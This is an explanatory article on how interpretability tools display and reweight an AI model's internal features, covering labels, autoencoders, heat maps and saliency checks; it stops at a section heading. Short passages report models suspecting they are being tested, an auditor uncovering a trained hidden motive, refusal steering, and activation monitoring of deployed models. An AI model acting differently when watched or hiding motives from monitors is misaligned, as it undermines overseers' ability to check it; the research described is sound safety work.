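# Displaying an AI model's internal features so that people can inspect and reweight them

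## What a feature is, and three things called its weight

An AI model turns its input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a medical record, into long lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what models learn and how they arrive at their outputs, look for recognisable properties in those numbers, such as the language of a text or a dog in a picture. They call such a property a feature. They draw features as heat maps, two-dimensional plots and graphs so that people can inspect them. Some interfaces add a control, often a slider, that lets people make a feature count for more or less.

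The hope behind these controls is that people who can see what a model has learned will be able to correct it. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an October 2026 essay on interpretability, describes a bold version of this hope, in which people with far better tools than exist now could turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating and deception and turn up the good parts. What a control could achieve depends first on what it adjusts, but researchers use "feature" for several different objects and "weight" for several different quantities.

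### Activations and features

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a learned number, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. A layer's activations form its activation vector, and a representation is the pattern of activations with which a model encodes an input or a concept. Transformers, the networks behind today's chatbots, also pass a running vector from layer to layer, and each layer takes it as input and adds its own output to it. A language model computes new vectors for every token, which is a word or piece of a word.

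In the simplest sense, a feature is an input variable, such as the floor area in a model of house prices or the word "refund" in a model that sorts customers' emails. Someone chose the variable before training and can say what it measures.

A feature can also be a single neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron whose activation is high whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. If forcing that neuron up or down also moved the model's output towards or away from blue things, researchers could reasonably treat it as the model's feature for blue. Many neurons don't seem to match a single concept. A famous one in an early image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) concluded largely because of them that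 the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

Much of the field therefore turned to directions. An activation vector can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each entry, and a direction is a fixed set of proportions across those axes. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a plain-language guide, uses a toy model with three neurons whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when the subject is cats. The arrow from the origin to that point is a cat direction. To measure how far a new input lies along it, we multiply each of the input's activations by the matching entry of the cat direction and add the results. Activations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 give 0.72 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.86, while activations of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 give only 0.08.

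According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode concepts as directions of this kind. A related idea, superposition, is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Barez and colleagues treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation. It works for many concepts, but researchers have also found representations that curve or spread over several interacting parts of the space. Finding one direction for a concept also doesn't mean finding every way the model encodes it. For example, researchers can push a model towards or away from refusing requests along a single direction, but the model may still encode refusal elsewhere in other forms.

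*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds another use of the word "feature", for a node in a circuit. A circuit is a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. Its nodes are usually neurons or directions, so this use of the word describes a role more than another kind of object.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that people say "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a neuron, and for the property in the world that it tracks, such as positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second its content. A display usually mixes the two. Its numbers come from the vehicle, and any slider acts only on the vehicle, but its caption, the feature label, names a content that a person or another model has proposed.

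### How researchers find directions

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. To find a direction for positive sentiment, they collect positive and negative texts, run the model on each, record the activation vectors and fit the probe to tell the two groups apart. A linear probe predicts ŷ = g(w·h + b), where h is the activation vector, w is the direction, with one coefficient for each entry of h, b is a constant and g turns the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it, and a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting accidental patterns. To check for accidental patterns, researchers train the same probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies. To test whether the model uses the information, they remove the direction from the activations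 and see whether the model's behaviour changes. An unchanged output is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since the model may also hold it in a second place, as Barez and colleagues note.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder does not require someone to choose a property in advance. It is a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder converts the vector h into a much longer list z of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a direction and adds the results to give a reconstruction ĥ. The standard version learns by minimising ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣ|zᵢ|, the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength, scaled by λ. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used a variant that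 drops the penalty and keeps only the 32 largest strengths. They applied it to the running vector after the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small language model from Microsoft. Their dictionary holds 24,576 directions, eight times the vector's 3,072 entries, and at most 32 features are active for each token. The directions come without names. Williams and colleagues observe that the experimenter's settings can yield more or fewer features, finer or coarser, and that researchers lack a principled way to choose among the results.

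Recent work has reopened the question of whether autoencoders are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as the ones autoencoders learn. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step of a language model's run, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, sampled what neurons add to the running vector and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases.

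The boldest estimate comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. It estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata concedes that the figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as "one thing". Much of the disagreement is about that standard, which also matters for a display of neurons.

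### Three senses of feature weight

An interface that offers to reweight a feature may be changing any of three quantities.

**A weight in a distance.** In a measure of similarity, the weight sets how much a difference in one feature adds to the distance between two items a and b:

d(a, b) = √(Σ wᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)²)

Suppose two film reviews are alike except that one mentions the director twice and the other never does. With every weight at 1, the distance between them is 2. If the weight for mentions of the director is zero, the distance is also zero, and a plot based on it would put both reviews on the same spot. The new weight changes only the rule for which items count as alike and leaves the reviews as they were.

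**A coefficient in a prediction formula.** Here the weight is the amount by which the output moves when the feature rises by one unit and everything else stays put:

ŷ = b + Σ βᵢxᵢ

The xᵢ are the features' values, the βᵢ their coefficients and b a constant. A coefficient is the same for every input.

**The strength of a direction during a run.** If the linear hypothesis holds, an activation vector is approximately a sum of directions φᵢ, each multiplied by a strength αᵢ:

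h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢ(x)φᵢ

The strength depends on the input x, and in a language model it changes from token to token. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the direction the "feature vector" and the strength the "feature activation". Other terms can be confusing. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) calls the directions an autoencoder's "decoder weights" and the strengths "coefficients", but these coefficients, unlike the βᵢ above, vary with the input. Reweighting a feature in this sense means overriding its strength while the model runs. O'Brien and colleagues, for instance, held one feature's strength at 10 or 12 whatever the prompt. This is a form of steering, which means changing a model's activations along a feature's direction to change its output.

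### Weights, activations and attributions

Engineers also use "weights" for the numbers on the connections between neurons, which a model learns during training and which then stay fixed from one input to the next. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compare these weights to the instructions of a compiled program, and the neurons to the registers or variables that hold values while the program runs. An attribution is an estimate of how much a feature contributed to a particular output on a particular input.

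A single neuron shows the difference between weights, activations and contributions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as multiplying a fixed vector by its activation and adding the result to the running vector. The fixed vector consists of weights, the activation depends on the input, and their product is the neuron's contribution at that point. The neuron's contribution to the final output is harder to establish because later layers transform what it added. Researchers have several methods for estimating it, but Barez and colleagues report that the methods can give substantially different results for the same input. Despite their name, a transformer's "attention weights", which set how much it draws on each earlier token, differ for every input, so they behave like activations.

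A small formula keeps all three quantities in view. Suppose a program scores film reviews by counting phrases of praise, complaints and mentions of the director:

score = 2.0 × praise − 1.5 × complaint + 0.8 × mentions-the-director

One review contains three phrases of praise, one complaint and two mentions of the director.

| Feature | Coefficient (weight) | Value in this review (activation) | Contribution (attribution) |
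|---|---|---|---|
| praise | 2.0 | 3 | 6.0 |
| complaint | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| mentions-the-director | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 |

The score is 6.1. A bar chart of the coefficients would show complaints as more important than mentions of the director, 1.5 against 0.8, while a chart of the contributions would put mentions of the director slightly ahead, 1.6 against 1.5. Both charts are accurate, but a viewer who mistakes one for the other will draw the wrong conclusion about this review.

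If someone decides that naming the director should not affect the score, they can set the last coefficient to zero. The score then drops by 1.6, exactly the contribution in the table, to 4.5. The other two rows don't change, and neither does the score of any review that never mentions the director. In a network with many layers, the effect isn't guaranteed to be this limited, because each later layer computes from the altered vector and may respond in ways unrelated to directors.

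The arithmetic doesn't show whether 4.5 is a better score than 6.1. Judging that requires a standard, such as the reviewers' star ratings, and a held-out test, which measures the scorer on reviews that neither the model nor the person editing it has seen. If reviewers tend to name the director when they liked the film, the coefficient was informative and the edit has made the scorer worse.

### The argument for letting people reweight features

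The claim that people who can see a model's features can correct the model rests on five premises.

1. The displayed unit has a meaning that a person can name.
2. The display is faithful: it shows what the model computes. Barez and colleagues separate this from being plausible, which requires only that an explanation seem reasonable to people.
3. The viewer reads the display correctly, and does not, for example, mistake a contribution for a coefficient.
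4. Changing the weight changes the labelled thing and little else. Any other change is a side effect.
5. The person chooses changes that improve the model on unseen cases.

The review scorer satisfies some of these by construction, because its author picked the variables, the formula is the entire model, and each term is separate from the others. For a neuron or a direction inside a large network, each of those points needs evidence, starting with whether anyone can say what the unit means.

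## Whether people can name what a feature means

The variables in the review scorer had names before anyone wrote the formula. In a network, training produces a feature, such as a neuron or a direction, and someone then has to work out what to call it. The first premise holds only if people can use the resulting label to predict when the feature will and won't be active.

### How a feature gets its label

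Researchers first run the model on a large collection of text and record the feature's activation at every token (for an autoencoder's feature, this is its strength). They then show the passages where the activation is highest on a feature page. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such pages for open models, has one for feature 8970 of an autoencoder for Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B. The page draws on 16,384 passages of 128 tokens each, about 2.1 million tokens in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, labeled the feature "clamping".

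A feature page can also show which words the feature makes the model more likely to produce. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calculates this by multiplying the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the model's last vector into a score for each possible next token. The direction promotes the words with the highest results and suppresses those with the lowest. The calculation leaves out what later layers do with the direction, so it is only a rough guide.

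Someone then has to turn this evidence into a description. A person can do this for a few features, but Li and colleagues studied autoencoders with 16,384 features at each of 26 layers in one small Google model, about 426,000 in total. Language models therefore write most labels. GPT-4o-mini wrote these from the passages that activated each feature most strongly. A chatbot user who sees a named slider may be reading a label written the same way.

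### How researchers score a label

A label amounts to a prediction about when the feature will be active. To test it, researchers give the label to a judge, usually another language model, and compare the judge's predictions with the real activations on new text. Tigges and colleagues ran three versions of this test on labels for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer model in the same family.

In the detection test, the judge reads a passage and predicts whether the neuron will fire in it. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is a fairly easy comparison. If a neuron is active only for Colorado, the label "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as the label "Colorado", since few random passages mention any state. Adding passages about Utah and Kansas to the test would show which label is better.

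The simulation test asks for more detail. The judge predicts the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers check whether the predictions can stand in for the neuron. They switch the neuron off, which makes the model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated activations in its place. The score is roughly

recovery = (E_off − E_simulated) / (E_off − E_best)

where each E is the model's prediction error and E_best is the lowest error that any such replacement could reach. If switching the neuron off raised the error by 0.010 and the best replacement could remove 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean that the simulated values removed about 0.006. Tigges and colleagues report a recovery of 73%, but for strong activations only.

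In the third test, a model used the description to write text that should activate the neuron. These passages activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions name something that activates the neurons. The test can't rule out that other things activate them too, because text written to match a description will rarely contain those other things.

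High average scores can also be misleading. Autoencoder features from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, often score about as well on common summary measures as features from a trained network. A score is more informative when reported alongside the score for a random network.

### Three ways a label can fail

**The top examples leave out weaker activations.** Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly on other voyages, steam engines and other technologies of the period. A page showing only the passages with the strongest activations would support the label "Titanic" and leave a reader puzzled when the neuron activated on a passage about a steam engine. Some features match their labels much less closely. According to *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a feature that researchers took to mean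 "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection at all.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect on later layers when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A label that fits a neuron's strongest activations may therefore cover most of what the model uses the neuron for. The label is less helpful to someone studying a passage on which the neuron is only slightly active.

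The choice of text can mislead people in a similar way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues used four datasets to collect the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme in one dataset and a different theme in another. They call this an interpretability illusion and attribute it partly to the fact that any ordinary collection of text covers only a small part of possible English. Shone and Dunlap list the finding among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons, but Bolukbasi and colleagues saw the same effect with directions. They advised testing a description on several datasets. The Neuronpedia page for "clamping" and the labels in ConceptViz both rely on a single dataset, a public collection called the Pile.

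**One concept splits across several features.** An autoencoder with a larger dictionary has room for narrower features, so a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary may have several in a large one. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a demonstration of ConceptViz, a user searched for "superhero" and found feature 6610, labelled "references to superhero characters and their narratives", which responded strongly to names such as Superman and Batman. The same names also activated feature 9638, which responded to Harry Potter as well but not to Hercules or to Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The user concluded that 6610 stood for heroes in general and 9638 for characters from entertainment franchises. A user who found only 6610 would have a correct label but miss part of how the model represents superheroes.

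Neurons can divide in much the same way. Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that a small version might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars. In language models, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so a person could still interpret them, but no single label would identify them all.

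**One feature serves several concepts.** Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron that mainly represents Colorado but occasionally represents tornadoes. *NeuronScope* (2026) gives such neurons several labels. A group of language-model agents splits each neuron's description into single, testable conditions, groups those with similar meanings and interprets each group separately. A neuron might get one label for causal context and another for the use of prepositions. At layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the method's first stage produced about five groups per neuron on average.

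Knowing what activates a neuron may also give little idea of what the neuron does. In a version of the same Llama model, Shone and Dunlap found a neuron with one simple job, adding the token "John". It does this in two unrelated settings: text about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automated label describes only when it activates and doesn't mention John.

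### Tests with people

Most of these scores come from language models acting as judges, but the question is whether people can name what a feature means. Zimmermann and colleagues tested people directly in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). Participants saw images that activated a unit in a vision model strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images they thought would activate it more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine models. Neither larger models nor more training data made the units easier to understand, and none of the newer models had units that were easier to understand than those of GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

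This design measures whether a person's idea of a feature predicts anything, even if the person can't put that idea into words. Other studies have used a looser measure. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of earlier work on language models, reports that people could quickly find a clear hypothesis for 35% of neurons in an ordinary network and for 60% after a change to the function that computes activations. A quick hypothesis can still be wrong, and the change may have made some of the remaining features harder to find.

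ConceptViz, a more recent system, is meant to help people catch wrong labels. A user types in a concept, and the system compares it with every feature's label, using vectors that represent the meaning of short texts. It suggests which layer to look at and draws a map of that layer's features. Features with similar labels are close together on the map, whether or not their directions are similar. The search also relies on the labels, so it can't find a feature whose label leaves out the concept. A search for "John" would probably miss the neuron that adds that name.

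When the user picks a feature, the system plots sample passages on a chart. The horizontal axis ranks the passages by how close their meaning is to the label, and the vertical axis ranks them by the feature's highest activation in each. If the label is good, the points lie near the diagonal. A passage with high activation but little similarity to the label suggests that the label is incomplete. A passage with high similarity but low activation suggests that the label is too broad.

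In one demonstration, a user examined feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". The chart showed a passage with a high activation that was far from the label in meaning. The passage used "plant" to mean a factory, so the feature was responding to the word as well as to vegetation. The user confirmed this by typing in new sentences containing "plant". The user also varied the feature's strength while the model wrote about a garden, and a higher strength produced more botanical words. The garden test alone would have supported the original label without revealing that the feature also responded to factories.

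Li and colleagues evaluated the system with 12 computer science students, who had all done research on language models and knew something about sparse autoencoders. After 20 minutes of training, the students spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their own choice. On a five-point scale, their average ratings of the system's parts, workflow and ease of use ranged from 4.33 to 4.67. These ratings and the students' interview comments show that they liked the system, but the study didn't measure how often they chose the right feature or noticed a bad label. It also didn't compare the system with another tool, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that beginners might find the system harder to use. A version of Zimmermann's prediction task, given to people with and without the chart, would be a more direct test.

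### Neurons or directions

Some labels may be bad because people labelled the wrong unit. The usual argument for labelling autoencoder directions instead of neurons is that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic cited one that responds to both cats and cars. Researchers mostly blamed superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores some unrelated features in the same ones, so a second network, the autoencoder, has to separate them.

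Superposition is only one possible cause, though. As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, a neuron can be polysemantic without it.

Cammarata, who helped establish the usual view, now rejects it. After re-examining the images for the cat-and-car neuron, Cammarata concluded that it detects V shapes, which cat faces and the fronts of cars share. This label is more than a new name for a mixture, because people can use it to predict what else will activate the neuron. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for foxes' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

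Cammarata's alternative explanation is "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to respond to more and more related things, step by step. One neuron at first detected only the letters "iy", then also "diy", and eventually the full phrase "do it yourself", where "i" and "y" are never adjacent. Without the middle step, "iy" and "do it yourself" would look unrelated. Cammarata also blames poor tools and network design. The cat-and-car neuron belongs to InceptionV1, another name for the GoogLeNet model in Zimmermann's experiment, and almost none of the neurons in that model's last layer were easy to interpret. After some ordinary design improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% were.

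The figures for language models are harder to compare. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, while the recent estimate is roughly 90%. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, welcomes the work but notes that the two numbers don't measure the same thing. One difference is that they come from different models. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, in which Cammarata and current AI tools examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model used in the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. This comparison uses the same model as the 2023 project but a different standard for success.

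Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. They found that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. These results don't necessarily conflict with the five groups per neuron in *NeuronScope*, because a neuron may respond to five kinds of input over a whole collection of text and still add only one concept each time. A label that covers every case would then need several parts, while a display for a single input could show just the part that applies.

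Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is less impressed, calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. Several of Cammarata's examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries about completeness. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks, and neither label would reveal the plan even if both were correct.

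Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes the middle position that transformers use something like superposition in the running vector, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in their neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference between features. If Linsefors is right, people could label neurons directly but would still need learned directions to read the running vector. The features in ConceptViz and the "clamping" feature on Neuronpedia are such directions, so a lack of superposition in neurons would not make their labels more accurate.

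Some evidence suggests that neuron labels are already useful. In their second article, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons using both automated descriptions and what each neuron adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

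### Describing a whole activation vector in words

A newer approach does without a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a system that takes the activation vector for one token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. A first language model, the verbalizer, turns the vector h into text. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original vector. The researchers train the two together, rewarding the verbalizer for text that leads to a better reconstruction ĥ. They report the share of the variation in the vectors that the reconstruction captures:

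1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first train both models on summaries of the text leading up to each token, which brings the score to about 0.3–0.4. Further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

A high score shows that the text carries information about the vector, but it doesn't show that every sentence in the text is true. The reconstruction goal doesn't require readable language, but early training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far keep the text readable. The descriptions still contain invented details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a description that claimed a short poem about a carrot contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". The general theme is usually more reliable than the details. For a text about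 a historical dynasty, a description might name a king from that dynasty whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true.

Researchers can check an invented phrase against the text, but they need another kind of test for a claim about what the model is planning. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit words in the description with mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's vector. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This supports the description, although the researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens.

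The descriptions have also led to discoveries that people could confirm independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that it had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian, which led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. In a separate test, an AI auditor tried to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small model. Without access to the training data that had created the motive, it succeeded 12–15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools.

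Descriptions of what a model believes are hard to check because no one can observe its beliefs directly. For example, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The difference is in the expected direction, and making test scenarios more realistic lowered the measured suspicion, but neither result shows whether 26% is correct. Neuronpedia has asked for reliable benchmarks for these descriptions that are hard to game. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it writes hundreds of tokens for every vector it describes.

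Anthropic nevertheless relies increasingly on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this translation is proving tractable, while fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The translations are also needed more, because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic now uses them to monitor deployed models, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

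## Heat maps

A label names a feature, but someone checking a particular prediction also needs to know where in the input the feature was active and whether it affected the output. Interfaces usually show this with heat maps, which use colour to represent numbers. The second premise, that a display is faithful, fails if a heat map misrepresents the model. Even when the map is accurate, people can misread it, contrary to the third premise that viewers read the display correctly.

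### What the colours stand for

An activation map colours the parts of an input where one feature is active. Feature pages do this with the words of a passage, and *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (Lu and Perer, 2022) does it with mammograms. The network in that paper has convolutional layers, which apply the same small detectors at every position in an image. Each detector produces a grid of activations called a channel. Lu and Perer treat each channel in the last convolutional layer as one neuron and highlight the places where its activation is in the top 1% of its values across all their images. Because each neuron has its own threshold, a highlighted activation for one neuron can be much lower than a highlighted activation for another.

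In Lu and Perer's system, a radiologist can outline a suspicious area on a scan, and the system finds neurons whose highlighted areas overlap with the outline. A match shows that the neuron was active in the outlined area, but the model's output may not have depended on it. Lu and Perer acknowledge that the system has not yet been extensively evaluated.

An attribution map colours each pixel or word by its estimated influence on an output, such as an image model's score for "wolf". For images, researchers usually call it a saliency map. It doesn't show the features between input and output, which require a graph.

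A grid of activations has a row for each unit and a column for each input, and the colour of a cell shows how strongly the unit responded to the input. The grid lets people compare hundreds of units at once, but it doesn't show where in an image a unit responded.

Two saliency maps of the same photograph may explain different things. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) classifies maps by what they explain, such as the score for one specific class or for a broader group of classes, and warns that users may misinterpret the maps.

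### Two maps of one calculation

The simplest attribution map uses the gradient. For each input xᵢ, the gradient measures how fast the model's score S would change if that input rose very slightly:

gradient = ∂S/∂xᵢ

Another common map multiplies the gradient by the input's own value:

gradient × input = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

Suppose the whole model is f(x) = 2a − b, and the input is a = 1 and b = 3. The output is 2 − 3 = −1.

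| Input | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| b | 3 | −1 | −3 |

On the gradient map, a is more important than b, because raising a by 0.1 moves the output by 0.2 and raising b by 0.1 moves it by 0.1. On the other map, b is more important, because setting b to zero would change the output by 3 and setting a to zero would change it by 2. Both maps are correct, and they differ in the same way as the coefficients and contributions in the review scorer.

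A heat map's colour scale can mislead if the designer colours each input by the size of its number and ignores the sign. An input with a large negative number will then look like strong support for a high score, even though it pulls the score down.

In a network, the gradient also varies from input to input, and it can miss an influence that has levelled off. For example, if a score equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that, the gradient at x = 3 is zero, and so is gradient × input, although setting x to zero would remove the entire score. Integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, usually zero, to the actual input, then multiplying by the difference between the input and the baseline. Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the result is 3 × ⅓ = 1, the full score. For the linear formula above, with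 a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the same answer as gradient × input.

Grad-CAM, probably the best-known method for image models, works with the channels of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. If Aᵏ is channel k and Z is the number of positions in it, Grad-CAM first averages the gradient of the class score over all the positions in the channel:

gₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

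It then adds up the channels, each multiplied by its average gradient, and replaces negative totals with zero, an operation called ReLU:

map = ReLU(Σₖ gₖAᵏ)

Suppose a bird classifier has a channel for beaks with g = 0.5 and a channel for foliage with g = −0.2. Over the bird's head their activations are 4 and 1, so the map's value there is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. Over the leaves the activations are 0 and 5, which gives −1.0, shown on the map as zero. The leaves counted against the class, but on the map they look the same as an area that had no effect. The map is also only as detailed as the last layer's grid, so it looks blurry when an interface stretches it over the photograph.

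### Testing whether a map depends on the model

Anyone can check a map of 2a − b by hand, but nobody knows what the correct map for a large network looks like, so researchers rely on indirect tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that if a map reflects what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests of whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and redrew the map at each stage. The second shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels. This network did no better than chance on new images. If a method drew the same maps for it as for a properly trained network,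 those maps could not be showing how images relate to their correct labels.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, as did a method that combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as the gradient passes back through the network, and it tends to produce crisp, attractive pictures. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no model. A person who saw the outline of a bird might take it as evidence that the model had recognised the bird's shape.

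For gradient × input and integrated gradients, randomising the top layers scrambled the signs of the map's values almost at once, but the bird remained visible after several more rounds. Both methods multiply by the input, so some of the picture comes straight from the photograph. This effect is strongest when most pixels are zero, as in images of handwritten digits on a black background, because a zero pixel gets zero on the map whatever the model does.

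Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images could explain some of the failures on sanity checks. When a picture contains only a digit, a random network's map and a trained network's correct map may well both highlight it. They therefore built tasks in which the two maps ought to differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. In another, they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. On these tasks, both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

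Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) objected in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test gives higher scores to maps that change more. Random noise changes the most, so an uninformative map can get an excellent score. The gradients of deep networks often resemble noise, which may help the plain gradient pass. Randomising only the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation.

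An occlusion test blurs parts of an image, starting with those that a heat map marks as most important. If the map is right, the model's score should fall quickly. Guided backpropagation did substantially better on this test than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, even though it had done worse than all three on the randomisation test. A weakness of the occlusion test is that partly blurred photographs are unlike the model's normal inputs.

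These replies are all consistent with the original requirement. A map that would look the same for any model can't help someone debug a particular one. But a map may fail the test because of the images or the way researchers measure similarity, and passing is weak evidence that the map is right. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image model and took the low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as evidence that the maps highlight what the model responds to. If Binder and colleagues are right, noise could also have produced the low similarity.

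Researchers can check a heat map more directly by building the flaw it should reveal into a model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate age from hand X-rays, after pasting a hospital tag onto every X-ray from children who had not reached puberty. The tag was a spurious cue, meaning it predicted the label in the training data but had no real connection with age. They counted a model as flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its answer to the pre-puberty group more than 85% of the time, and as normal if the rate was below 10%.

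The maps of flawed models highlighted the tag, but the maps of normal models tended to highlight it too. Across this task and two others, the similarity between a normal model's maps and the map that a tag-reliant model should have produced averaged 0.41–0.81, depending on the method. Identical images would score 1, and two random images usually score far below 0.1. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, none of the methods revealed it reliably. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to investigate, for example by removing the tag and rerunning the model, but it doesn't establish that the model relied on the tag.

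### What people can tell from the maps

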